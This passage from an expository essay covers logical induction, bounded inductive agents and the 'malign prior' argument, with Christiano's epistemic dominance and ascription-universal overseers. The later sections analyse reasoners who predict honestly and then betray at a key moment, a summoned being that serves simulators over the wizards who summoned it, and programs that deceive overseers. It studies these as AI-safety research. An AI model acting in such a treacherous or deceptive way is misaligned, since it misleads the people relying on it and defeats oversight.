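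This also explains, in outline, why no trader exploits the market. If one did, its winnings would grow without limit, while the budgets would limit the other traders' total losses, so the combined trader would also win without limit. But the algorithm keeps the combined trader's possible gain on day n below 2^-n dollars, which adds up to less than a dollar over all days. A trader's influence on the market depends on its record, since a trader that has used up its budget can no longer move the prices and one that has won can stake its winnings.

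### Forecasts of unfinished programs

Suppose a program accepts a whole number n as input, runs for an enormous time, and always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove that it does so for every n. They do prove it for each n separately, since a complete record of the run is a proof, but the deductive process won't reach that proof until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" on day n still approaches a dollar as n grows.

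If the price did not approach a dollar, it would fall short by some margin, say ten cents, again and again. A trader could buy one share at 90 cents or less, wait for the run to finish, collect a dollar and start again. It would never risk more than 90 cents at a time, and after a thousand rounds it would have gained at least $100. The waits may be very long, but the criterion sets no deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

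The price of the general claim that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input stays below a dollar, even in the limit, because the axioms don't prove it. Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it sees all the instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit.

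An agent that wants to defer to the program also needs a credence for each possible output. As n grows, a logical inductor's prices on day n for "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" on input n come to add up to about a dollar, however long the run takes. If they added up to $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could sell one of each, pay out a dollar later and keep ten cents each time. Prices come to respect other logical relationships for similar reasons. For example, if an error in an auxiliary program always means that the main program prints 0, the price of "prints 0" comes to be at least as high as the price of the error.

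Sometimes the inductor can learn only a frequency. Suppose that, in some sequence of remote decimal digits of pi, no efficient method can pick out an infinite subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents and stays there until the inductor has the resources to compute the digit. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader that kept buying would gain about 2 cents per share on average. For binary digits, the price is 50 cents. The agent in the pi-digit coin example assumed a credence of 0.5 in each digit to arrive at 0.55 for heads. Logical induction supports that assumption with a theorem, but only for large n and only if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

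A good forecaster can still have a bad record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of pi. The right probability for each sentence is 50 percent. But if the sixth block is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, and if the seventh is then false, at most 10 percent are. Anyone who checked the forecasts against these frequencies would conclude that the probabilities were far too low after the sixth block and far too high after the seventh. Because all the sentences in a block depend on the same digit, even a block of a million provides only one independent test.

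The inductor has a firmer guarantee on any subsequence where an efficient program can determine whether each sentence is true before the next price is due. There, the average difference between price and truth approaches zero. So an agent should count the separate questions settled in a record, not just the forecasts.

### The limit and the universal distribution

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents per swing, without knowing when the next swing would come. The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and every sentence the axioms leave open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

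To prove the last point, suppose the price of an open sentence φ fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 50 cents, another when it was below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. Since the axioms never refute φ, there would always be a labelling on which each share was worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

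To compare the limiting prices with M, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language, about which the axioms say nothing. The limiting price of "b1 is false, b2 is true and b3 is true" then serves as a probability for the string 011. They state that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string x:

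limiting price of x ≥ C × M(x)

This is mixture dominance again, so taking logarithms, as in the proof of M's regret bound, shows that the limiting prices lose at most −log2 C bits more than M does on any data. The limiting prices also form a full distribution, whereas M is only a semimeasure. They give positive probability to some events that have probability zero under M, such as the event that the bits encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

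Logical induction doesn't give Solomonoff's followers a way around Putnam. Each day's prices are computable, but they may be far from their limit, which is uncomputable. An agent can approach the limit only through prices that may rise and fall, as with M's predictions of the next bit. But the daily prices have a guarantee that truncated runs of M lack. A logical inductor's prices must come to reflect any efficiently computable pattern in the theorems by day n, even when the deductive process needs far longer to confirm it. Longer runs of M can give worse predictions for an unknown length of time, and no theorem connects a truncated run to patterns that M will pick up later. Whether the guarantee for logical inductors justifies trusting the limit is a separate question.

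### Trust in later prices

An agent with a logical inductor has some price for a sentence on day 10, and it knows that the inductor will have done much more computation by day 1,024. The self-trust theorem describes how the inductor's earlier prices relate to its later ones. It uses a deferral function f, which assigns to each day n a later day f(n). The only other condition is that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that the inductor can identify day f(n) by the time it arrives. For example, f(n) = 2^n defers day 10 to day 1,024.

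The theorem also needs a way to express "the later price is above p" without a sharp boundary. For a small width δ, define a number B as follows:

- B = 0 if the later price is p or less
- B = (later price − p)/δ if the later price is between p and p + δ
- B = 1 if the later price is above p + δ

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, a later price of 0.69 gives B = 0, a price of 0.75 gives B = 0.5, and a price of 0.85 gives B = 1.

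Let φn be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. The threshold p and the width δ may also vary with n, as long as an efficient program can compute them. Write En for the expected value according to the prices on day n, and count φn as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that:

En(φn × B) ≳ p × En(B)

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. As long as En(B) doesn't also shrink to zero, we can divide both sides by it. Then the inductor's credence in φn on day n, conditional on the price on day f(n) being above p, is at least about p.

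The self-trust theorem has almost the same form as Simple Trust, the principle from Dorst and colleagues that an agent's credence in A should be at least t, given that the expert's is at least t. But Simple Trust is an exact condition on an agent's attitude to any expert, while the theorem is approximate, blurs the threshold, applies to one process's attitude to its own later outputs, and holds only eventually.

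The threshold must be blurred because a sentence can refer to its own price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, χ is false, so the credence in χ conditional on such a price should be 0. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require it to be at least 0.5. Suppose that on day n the inductor assigns high probability to a later price very close to 50 cents, and probability 0.5 to one above 50 cents. The sharp version would then require the probability that χ is true and the later price is above 50 cents, which should be 0, to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

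With the blurred threshold, a later price of 0.5001 and a width of 0.01 give B = 0.01. The inequality then falls short by only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and the shortfall shrinks as the later price approaches 0.5. Because of the blur, the theorem does not establish what the inductor should believe on learning that its later price is slightly above some exact number.

The theorem shows that the inductor's opinions about its future are coherent in the way van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires of a person's opinions. An outsider's reason to rely on the inductor has to be the exploitation criterion itself or the prices' actual record, because the theorem doesn't provide an independent one.

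### Applying M directly to mathematics

M already learns patterns in strings of bits, so applying it directly to provability might be simpler than using a market. cousin_it (2018) suggested this in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The proposal numbers the sentences of arithmetic and sets bit N to 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A search for proofs reveals bits in whatever order it finds them, and M's conditional probabilities for the other bits serve as probabilities for the unsettled sentences. cousin_it expected M to learn every computable regularity in these bits very quickly.

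Vanessa Kosoy, a commenter, asked which theorem guaranteed this. She knew that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict bits that follow a computable rule, even if the bits between them are unpredictable. But as far as she knew, nobody had proved that M will give two future bits the same probability if some rule makes them equal. A reasoner about mathematics mostly needs to learn relationships of this kind. cousin_it agreed and retracted the proposal.

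cousin_it also supplied a simple example of what can go wrong. A mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses. On one, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd ones are random. On the other, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even ones are random. The data are all 0s. Each odd bit supports the second hypothesis by a factor of two, and each even bit supports the first by the same factor. The weight of the first hypothesis therefore alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. Before each even bit, the mixture gives a 0 a probability of only 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, however many 0s it has seen. The regret bound still holds, because neither hypothesis predicts the whole sequence any better than the mixture does.

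M contains many more hypotheses, including "all bits are 0", so it wouldn't make this mistake. cousin_it would have been surprised to see M fail in a similar way, but had no proof that it couldn't. The argument was therefore retracted for lack of support, and nobody in the discussion showed that M fails to learn such regularities.

Garrabrant explained in the same discussion why logical induction avoids the problem. In a Bayesian mixture, every hypothesis has to predict every bit, so good predictions on some bits can make up for bad ones on others. Suppose all even bits are 1, the odd bits follow no program, and one hypothesis somehow predicts the odd bits perfectly. Its weight relative to a rival that guesses the odd bits doubles with each odd bit. If it occasionally gives an even bit only a 10 percent chance of being 1, its relative weight falls by a factor of ten, but four odd bits raise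 it by a factor of sixteen. This can continue forever, so the mixture never fully learns that even bits are 1. Logical induction uses a market, where a trader that can predict only the even bits can bet on those alone and profit each time their price is wrong.

cousin_it thought this was a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant accepted that, but only for cases in which the truth has probability zero under the prior. Mathematics is such a case for any mixture of computable hypotheses, because no program correctly predicts provability for every sentence.

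Wei Dai raised a more practical difficulty. A short program could search all proofs of up to 10^100 characters, print the correct bit for each sentence it settles, and toss a coin for the rest. This program would fit everything that a realistic proof search found, and it is hard to think of a different kind of program, of similar length, that would fit as well. M would therefore give nearly all its weight to programs like this one, and its advice would amount to running the enormous search. Logical induction excludes such programs by requiring traders to be efficient. A speed prior would penalise them too, as cousin_it suggested, but it would still give no guarantee about relationships between bits.

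### Testing advice by following it

A logical inductor produces prices but does not determine how to use them or which sentences deserve more computing time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea to an agent that has to act. For each decision in a sequence, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a specific reward for following it.

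The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must have evidence for rejecting it. The agent gets this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation on infinitely many occasions and keeping a record of the total rewards minus the total promises on those occasions. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

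For example, at decision t the agent can choose between a known amount x and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. The amount x can change from one decision to the next. If the agent can't predict the digits, choosing the digit gives it an average reward of 0.5.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average change in the record per test |
|---|---|---|
| take the known amount | x | 0 |
| take the digit | 0.4 | +0.1 |
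| take the digit | 0.9 | −0.4 |

After a thousand tests, the hypothesis that promises 0.9 has a record of about −400, and the agent may ignore it. The other two hypotheses deliver what they promise, so the agent can reject them only finitely often. From some point on, its estimate must be at least x and at least 0.4. The same argument works for promises of 0.49, 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the estimate must be at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn that much. If it can't predict the digits, then in all but a vanishing share of decisions it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known amount when x is above 0.5.

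The agent has to give up reward to test a hypothesis, because it sees only the reward of the option it chose. A logical inductor doesn't have this problem, because the deductive process prints its theorems regardless of the bets on them. When the known amount is 0.6, each test of the digit reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 on average. However, the agent can test less often over time. If it tests a hypothesis at decisions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million decisions, and the average loss per decision approaches zero.

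The agent can apply this method directly to a predictor such as a truncated run of M. It treats "bet as the truncated run recommends" as one hypothesis among many, follows it occasionally, and defers to it more if its predictions hold up. "Bet as M itself would" can't be one of these hypotheses, because no program can compute M's recommendations. A record of prediction can therefore support trust in particular approximations to M, but not in M itself.

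### Early prices

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the inductor's price for a well-behaved sequence stays within that margin, but the theorems put no limit on how late that day is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on day 23. The same would be true if its first trillion days were ruined this way, because a trader can't make unlimited profits in a finite time. So if an agent knows only that a market satisfies the criterion, it has no reason to trust today's price for the 10^100th digit of pi. The same problem arises for agents that aren't markets. An agent of the kind that Oesterheld and colleagues describe will learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but they concede that it need not do so "out-of-the-box".

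They reply that no stronger guarantee is possible. In their view, no theory could tell us what odds to accept when betting with colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture, so a theory of bounded rationality must be about learning over a long series of decisions. The reply has some merit, because the best possible program for any single yes-or-no question just prints the right answer, and no general theory can tell a limited agent which program that is. But they explain why the guarantee is missing without giving the agent anything to use instead.

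The logical induction criterion allows absurd prices on day 23, but the algorithm has no step that would make them absurd. Its early prices depend on which traders it includes first and how much weight it gives them. In the discussion of cousin_it's proposal, Kosoy described logical induction as depending on a collection of traders plus a "prior" over them, adding that more than one trader may be important for understanding the same environment. Choosing this weighting is much like choosing a reference machine for M, and Solomonoff's advice to choose a machine that suits the field would apply equally well. An agent that has to act on early prices is therefore relying on its choice of weights. It can rely on the record of prediction only later, and the theorems don't establish how much later.

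The agent could also look at how a particular inductor has performed. If its prices for the outputs of ten thousand programs were accurate, the agent has a reason to expect good prices for the next similar program. People trust forecasters on the same basis, also without a theorem that guarantees tomorrow's forecast. But this reason depends on the next program being similar to the earlier ones, and a program that is too hard to run differs from all the finished ones in at least that respect.

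### Can probabilities express uncertainty about mathematics?

Some statisticians make a more basic objection, that coherent probabilities can't represent uncertainty about mathematics at all. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) start from the challenge, which they attribute to Savage, of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They consider Bruno de Finetti's betting game, in which a person's prices are coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, because a digit of pi is a constant, so the only coherent price for a claim about it is the right answer.

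Seidenfeld and colleagues list two existing strategies for meeting the challenge. The first drops the requirement that a person who assigns probabilities to some claims must also assign them to all logical combinations of those claims. The pi-digit coin example was similar, in that its eight cases were kept apart from the rest of arithmetic. The second strategy uses Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who holds back some of the information, which violates the rule that one should use all one's evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves propose accepting that the person's prices are incoherent and using the rate of incoherence, the size of the guaranteed loss relative to the stakes, as a guide.

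Suppose a program must print 0, 1 or 2, and an agent will pay 40 cents for a share in any of the three outputs, where a share pays a dollar if the program prints that output. Someone can sell the agent one share of each for $1.20, pay out a dollar later and keep 20 cents. At 34 cents each, the same bets yield only 2 cents, so those prices are still incoherent, but much less so. The agent can use the size of this guaranteed loss to assess its prices on a single day, which the logical induction criterion doesn't let it do.

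The incoherence can also affect bets that aren't about mathematics. If the agent in the pi-digit coin example gave each digit a weight of 0.6, its averages would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.66 for heads and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.54 for tails. These add up to 1.2, so someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against the agent on an ordinary coin toss. The agent can avoid this by rescaling the two weights to 0.5 each before it averages.

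Garrabrant and colleagues claim that a logical inductor becomes coherent in the limit, not that it is coherent on any particular day. They can also deny that every sure loss shows irrationality. Someone who has computed a digit of pi can win money from someone who hasn't, but this shows only that the winner has done more computing. Under their criterion, a loss counts against the inductor only if it is part of an unlimited series of losses that an efficient program could have found.

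An agent can't calculate its rate of incoherence for a single unknown digit. If it prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, the guaranteed loss on a one-dollar share is 90 cents if the digit is a 7 and 10 cents if it isn't, so the agent can't know its rate until it knows the digit. It can calculate the rate for the three outputs because it already knows that exactly one of them will occur. The rate can therefore guide an agent on logical relationships that it recognises, but not on whether 10 cents is a better price than 30 for an unknown digit. To judge that, the agent still has to look at how often similar digits have turned out to be 7s.

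## Trust that requires understanding the program

An agent can't use past predictions to tell apart two programs that have made the same predictions so far. Suppose one program forecasts the weather from a model of the atmosphere. A second program does the same until the morning of a rocket launch, when it prints whatever forecast would suit a rival company. Each correct forecast before that morning raises the agent's credence in both programs by the same factor, so even a thousand correct forecasts leave the odds between them unchanged. On the fifth view, an agent can decide between the programs only by understanding why a program predicts well, and it should trust the program only as far as that understanding goes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has done the most to develop this view. His main example is the universal distribution M, which mixes the predictions of all programs,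 regardless of how they work.

### The malign prior argument

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that reasoners with goals of their own may control many of M's most important predictions. People now call a prior malign if such reasoners partly set its predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of M in which this would matter. People want to know what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, without waiting the year. They give a predictor based on M the data from a sensor, ask it what the person will write, and act on the answer, so a reasoner that controlled this one prediction would also control what they do next.

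Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. It has five premises:

1. Some short programs run whole universes. M weights programs by length and ignores running time, so a short program keeps its weight even if it computes for billions of simulated years.
2. Evolution produces reasoners with goals in some of these universes, and they gradually gain control of more and more of their surroundings.
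3. Some of the reasoners discover that their universe has simple laws, and infer that what happens in it contributes to M's predictions.
4. Some of those care about other universes, and look for decisions that someone there will base on M.
5. They arrange for their universe's output to match the data behind such a decision, so that the program containing them keeps its weight. When a false prediction would be most valuable to them, they make one.

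The premises use "some" throughout, and Xu compares the argument to a claim that something exists. One simple universe with interested reasoners would be enough for the argument, provided no much shorter program predicts the same data equally well.

The shortest way to predict a sensor on Earth could involve simulating another universe. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10, in which the programmer has to type every character of a command ten times. Almost any long program is shorter if the programmer types only the command that runs ordinary Python this way and writes the rest in ordinary Python. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

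The reasoners also need a place in their universe from which the program reads its output. In Xu's example, a program somewhere in M simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could decide what it predicts by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so reasoners in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule) would look for places that take fewer bits to describe, such as the cells that were on at the start.

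### Counting the bits

A direct model computes the data from the process that produces them. For a sensor on Earth, it contains the laws and starting conditions of our universe, plus a description of where and when to read the sensor. This description may be long, because the laws of physics don't distinguish a sensor from a patch of dust. Reasoners who want to imitate the sensor have to pick out the same place, but they choose only among places where they could gain influence. Each time this restriction halves the options, their description of the place gets one bit shorter. Their program therefore gets more weight than the direct model if this saves more bits than it takes to produce the reasoners.

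To estimate the bits needed, Xu starts from the shortest known programs for the Game of Life, one of which contains about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern in an 8 by 8 box takes 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at long intervals takes about 2. Xu rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. To estimate the bits saved, Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the program for the reasoners' own universe is especially short, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, this saves another 10 bits.

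The illustrative table below combines Xu's guesses with two invented figures: 550 bits for picking out the sensor and 120 bits for the rarity of places where anyone uses a universal distribution.

| | Direct model | Program with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Simple universe, starting pattern and output channel | 0 | 128 |
| Picking out our universe and the sensor in it | 550 | 550 |
| Considering only places where someone uses a universal distribution | 0 | −120 |
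| Considering only suitable reference machines | 0 | −20 |
| Considering only important decisions | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 550 | 528 |

The program with reasoners is 22 bits shorter than the direct model, so it has 2^22, or about four million, times the weight. If only one civilisation in a thousand would try, its advantage falls by 10 bits, to 12. But if the invented figure of 120 bits were 60, the program with reasoners would be 38 bits longer than the direct model, even without the 10-bit reduction, and would have almost no influence. Xu's range for the reasoners' universe runs from 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, and nobody has shown that a pattern in an 8 by 8 box can lead to intelligent life. So the calculation explains how M could be malign, but it doesn't make this likely.

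A third kind of program could beat both. It would list the data that someone uses for an important decision with this prior, then predict from that list. It would get the same savings as the reasoners, but would contain no reasoners who could betray anyone. It would win only if a direct definition of "important decision made with this prior" takes fewer than 128 bits. Nobody has written these programs to compare their lengths, but Christiano expects that the definition usually takes more, because describing a prior within its own programming language is cumbersome, while a universe that evolves reasoners can be very simple.

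### What the regret bound allows

M's regret bound guarantees that M loses at most 550 bits more than the 550-bit direct model. This seems at first to rule out the problem, because malign programs lose weight with each false prediction and so can't keep making them.

But the bound counts every prediction equally, and an agent may care about one of them more than all the rest. Suppose the malign program in the table, which has four million times the direct model's weight, predicts perfectly for years and then gives probability 0 to the bit that comes next. If M contained only these two programs, it would give that bit a probability of about one in four million and lose 22 bits. The malign program's weight would then fall to 0, and the direct model would make all later predictions. The bound of 550 bits allows twenty-five errors this large, but a single one could ruin the only answer needed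 by the people who used M to find out what someone in a sealed room would write.

An agent that estimates M's output instead of running M has the same problem. Suppose it thinks M would give some claim a probability of 0.1 without interference, but has a credence of 0.3 that reasoners control M's output and will push it to 0.99. By the averaging formula, an agent that satisfies the deference equation would give the claim a probability of 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.37. The agent should abandon the equation here, because if it learned that M's output was 0.99, it should conclude that someone had tampered with the output.

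### Objections to the argument

The debate has taken place mostly in LessWrong posts, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the subject, lists ten of them from 2018 to 2025. An early objection was that a program that predicts well and then gives false predictions must be longer than one that only predicts well, because it needs an extra instruction to switch. Xu replies that the program contains a universe, and the reasoners in it decide when to switch, so the program needs no extra instruction.

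Another objection is that reasoners inside a program can't observe its output tape. They may not know which part of their universe the program reads, or whether it prints a 1 or a 0 for a given event. Intelligent life also appears late, when a program that reads a cell from the start has already printed a great deal. Xu answers that a direct model also has to skip a long early history, and that large starting times such as "a trillion" are short to write. The reasoners could also send the same message through many channels. A wrong guess about a channel wastes their effort, but the program in which the guess is right still counts towards M. These difficulties therefore add bits to the reasoners' side of the comparison, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

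Xu doubts that different groups of reasoners would cancel one another out, even though there is no reason for them all to want the same thing. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the reasoners in the simplest universe where anyone cares about a given decision may have most of the influence over it. If a hundred groups did have equal influence, they could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 percent, which would give each group all the influence one time in a hundred.

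nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a problem that goes back to M's incomputability. The reasoners live inside programs, so they can't compute M or simulate anyone who does. At most they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, though, and a program that runs an entire universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. So the reasoners can influence M but can't work out what its users will do, while they can study the users of fast priors but can't influence those priors. nostalgebraist adds that if the simulated users' procedure ran the reasoners' own program, the reasoners would be simulating themselves. The simulation would always lag behind, and might reach the moment when someone reads their output only after that moment had passed.

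Commenters replied that the reasoners don't need an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to believe without building a copy of the government. A chess program can choose good moves even if it treats play deep in the search as random. nostalgebraist agreed that approximations can work, but answered that small errors can completely change a problem when a system contains copies of itself, and that no one had shown they would be harmless in this case. One commenter suggested modelling the situation with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Another suspected that the reasoners could then send only random noise. They agreed that the question needed a formal model, but none of them had one. This is a serious gap because the argument depends entirely on how well limited reasoners can predict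 the users of something they can't compute.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes how he began as a sceptic. He had thought that if M gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners may interfere, then perhaps we should too, in which case nobody has been attacked. Sam Eisenstat persuaded him that the problem is specific to M, which models its data as the output of some program without assuming that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Under M, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star, so the direct model needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a thinking being. Reasoners who care only about decision-makers can take much of this information as given. An agent that knows it is a physical thing in its universe shouldn't be surprised to find itself in a place with computers.

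Wyeth calls the universe where someone uses M Predictoria, and the one that interferes Adversaria. He quotes Wei Dai's comparison of their lengths when both have the same physics:

- the real Predictoria: laws of physics + Predictoria's starting conditions + a pointer to the planet
- a simulated Predictoria: laws of physics + Adversaria's starting conditions + a pointer to the simulation

The two sums could well be close. Dai suggests that Adversaria would run a trillion simulations, which would together outweigh the original. But picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 extra bits, so if the copies are all equally hard to locate, their number gives no advantage.

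Wyeth argues that Adversaria's influence weakens over time, because a complete description of the simulation has to include the moment of intervention, and only a few moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,024 moments can have descriptions of under 10 bits, so they make up at most about one in a thousand of the first million. As these moments pass without interference, Predictoria learns that it probably isn't in this kind of simulation. But it learns this slowly, and the fear of interference would last longest at the important moments. Adversaria must also evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and care strongly about universes it can never visit. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that M "probably isn't malign" in practice.

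### Limits on computation

An agent that can't use M could use a smaller pool of programs, limited in length and running time. A commenter under Wyeth's post proposes this as a safer option, and another offers perhaps $400 for an argument that the pool's error bound rules out malign reasoners. The bound doesn't rule them out, for the same reason that M's bound doesn't. The pool may still contain none, because a limit on running time would usually exclude a program that has to evolve life first.

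Xu thinks a speed prior would probably reduce the problem in the same way, but cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs could also be malign. A program may search for another program and run it, and if the search has to be quick, it may settle for one that wastes time on its own goals. Xu also considers choosing the reference machine from precise historical data. Reasoners would then have to simulate that history in detail to find out which machine the agent was using.

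Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the case for malignity depends little on Solomonoff's method and that a more general argument can replace it. A review under Xu's post makes a similar point with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it sees the world from its own position and not a milkmaid's, concludes that someone is probably simulating it, and sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards. According to the reviewer, this requires only that the being prefer simple explanations, form hypotheses about its own observations instead of the world as a whole, and be intelligent enough to reason about other universes. A commenter objects that people don't stab their families because of a clever cosmological argument, and that a well-designed system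 could stop whenever its motives conflicted. The reviewer replies that motives always conflict somewhat, so the system would have to tolerate some conflict, and a strong enough simulation hypothesis would overcome any such threshold.

Logical inductors have the same weakness at any finite time. A trader may contain a reasoner who trades honestly for years and then spends the winnings to move one price. Suppose an honest trader orders 0.3 − p shares of a false sentence at price p, and the reasoner orders 9 × (0.9 − p). The orders cancel at 84 cents, although the honest trader alone would have set the price at 30 cents. The reasoner buys 0.54 shares and loses about 45 cents. It can't afford to do this forever, so the prices still have all the properties Garrabrant and colleagues prove for the limit. But an agent that needed the price that day gets a bad one, and couldn't have predicted this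 from the inductor's record.

### Epistemic dominance

If records can't exclude this kind of betrayal, the agent needs some way to say that it, or an overseer it trusts, understands a program well enough. Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality*, approaches this by comparing two sets of beliefs. Let E1 be the overseer's expectations and E2 the program's. One can't require E1 to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact usually moves some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the standpoint of a judge with expectations E. The overseer epistemically dominates the program, for this judge, if

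E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The judge may learn any such fact about what the overseer and the program believe. Its estimate of X must then equal the estimate it expects the overseer to have. A property is nice if it is simple to define and if, whenever it holds, close enough approximations to finitely many of the expectations would confirm it. This excludes facts such as "E1's estimate is exactly 0.5", much as the self-trust theorem for logical inductors blurs its threshold.

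The condition is stronger than trusting the overseer alone. Suppose the overseer gives a machine part a probability of 0.8 of lasting a year, and the program gives it either 0.9 or 0.3:

| Program's probability | How often the judge expects it | Judge's credence if the overseer dominates | Judge's credence if the overseer has missed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

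In both cases, a judge that hears only from the overseer has a credence of 0.8. In the last column, though, information from the program changes that credence, so the program has information about the part that the overseer lacks. Dominance rules this out, so if the program plans to deceive the overseer, a judge that knows about the plan still trusts the overseer and therefore doesn't expect the plan to work.

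Christiano isn't sure that the equation is exactly right, particularly when X is about the behaviour of E1 or E2. A modest overseer causes the same problem here as in the deference equation. If X is the claim that the overseer's probability for rain is between 0.6 and 0.7, a judge that learns X is true will be certain of it, but the overseer won't be.

### Beliefs inside a program

Most programs don't state their beliefs explicitly, so Christiano considers several ways of ascribing beliefs to them. One is to ask the program questions in some encoding and decode its answers. Another is to assume that it has a goal, such as winning at chess, and ask which beliefs would make its moves sensible. A third is to ask how its output depends on the facts. If it prints 1 for 113,327 but would have printed 0 had the number been composite, then in this sense it knows that the number is prime. Different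 methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and the overseer has to dominate all of those beliefs.

No single overseer can dominate every program, since some other program is always more sophisticated. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, A[C], one for each program C, where A[C] ideally needs only slightly more computing power than C. The family is ascription universal if each A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable method would ascribe to C. For example, A[C] could be a debate between two AI systems, judged by a human, with more rounds for more complex programs. In a more practical version, the debaters could also inspect C while it runs.

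He concedes that "reasonable" is the most informal part of the definition. His rule of thumb is that the method of ascription must not do the hard work of finding the answer. A method that looked up the true answer to every question and credited it to a thermostat would make the thermostat omniscient, and no overseer could compete with that. The rule excludes this case, but it is less clear how it applies to a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. The simulation may determine whether one of them is lying, but extracting the answer from the positions of the atoms could take a lot of work.

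Universality also depends on the judge. If the judge knows a fact that the overseer doesn't, it can't fully trust the overseer about that fact. Christiano gives the example of a debate arbitrated by Alice, which can't be universal from his standpoint unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Similarly, Google engineers might be satisfied that a system serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, are not. He hopes for a better definition based on justified belief, but notes that philosophers have long worked on that concept without producing what he needs.

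Christiano accepts that a judge's trust isn't a guarantee, because the overseer might be worse than the judge thinks. But in his view, we have reason to worry about a program when an argument leads us to expect harm, and dominance removes that expectation. He also warns that even if a judge doesn't expect any given program to fool the overseer, someone who searches through enough programs and chooses among them by their results may find one that does. The overseer must then dominate the whole search, including the selection.

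### Programs found by search

An overseer can't always achieve dominance by ignoring programs whose methods it doesn't understand. Christiano gives the example of a program that starts with labelled photographs, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels, and then runs it on a new photograph. The judge doesn't know how the program found by the search works, but its success so far is a reason to expect it to be right again. An overseer that ignored it would lack information the program contains, so to achieve dominance, the overseer has to extract whatever the program has learned.

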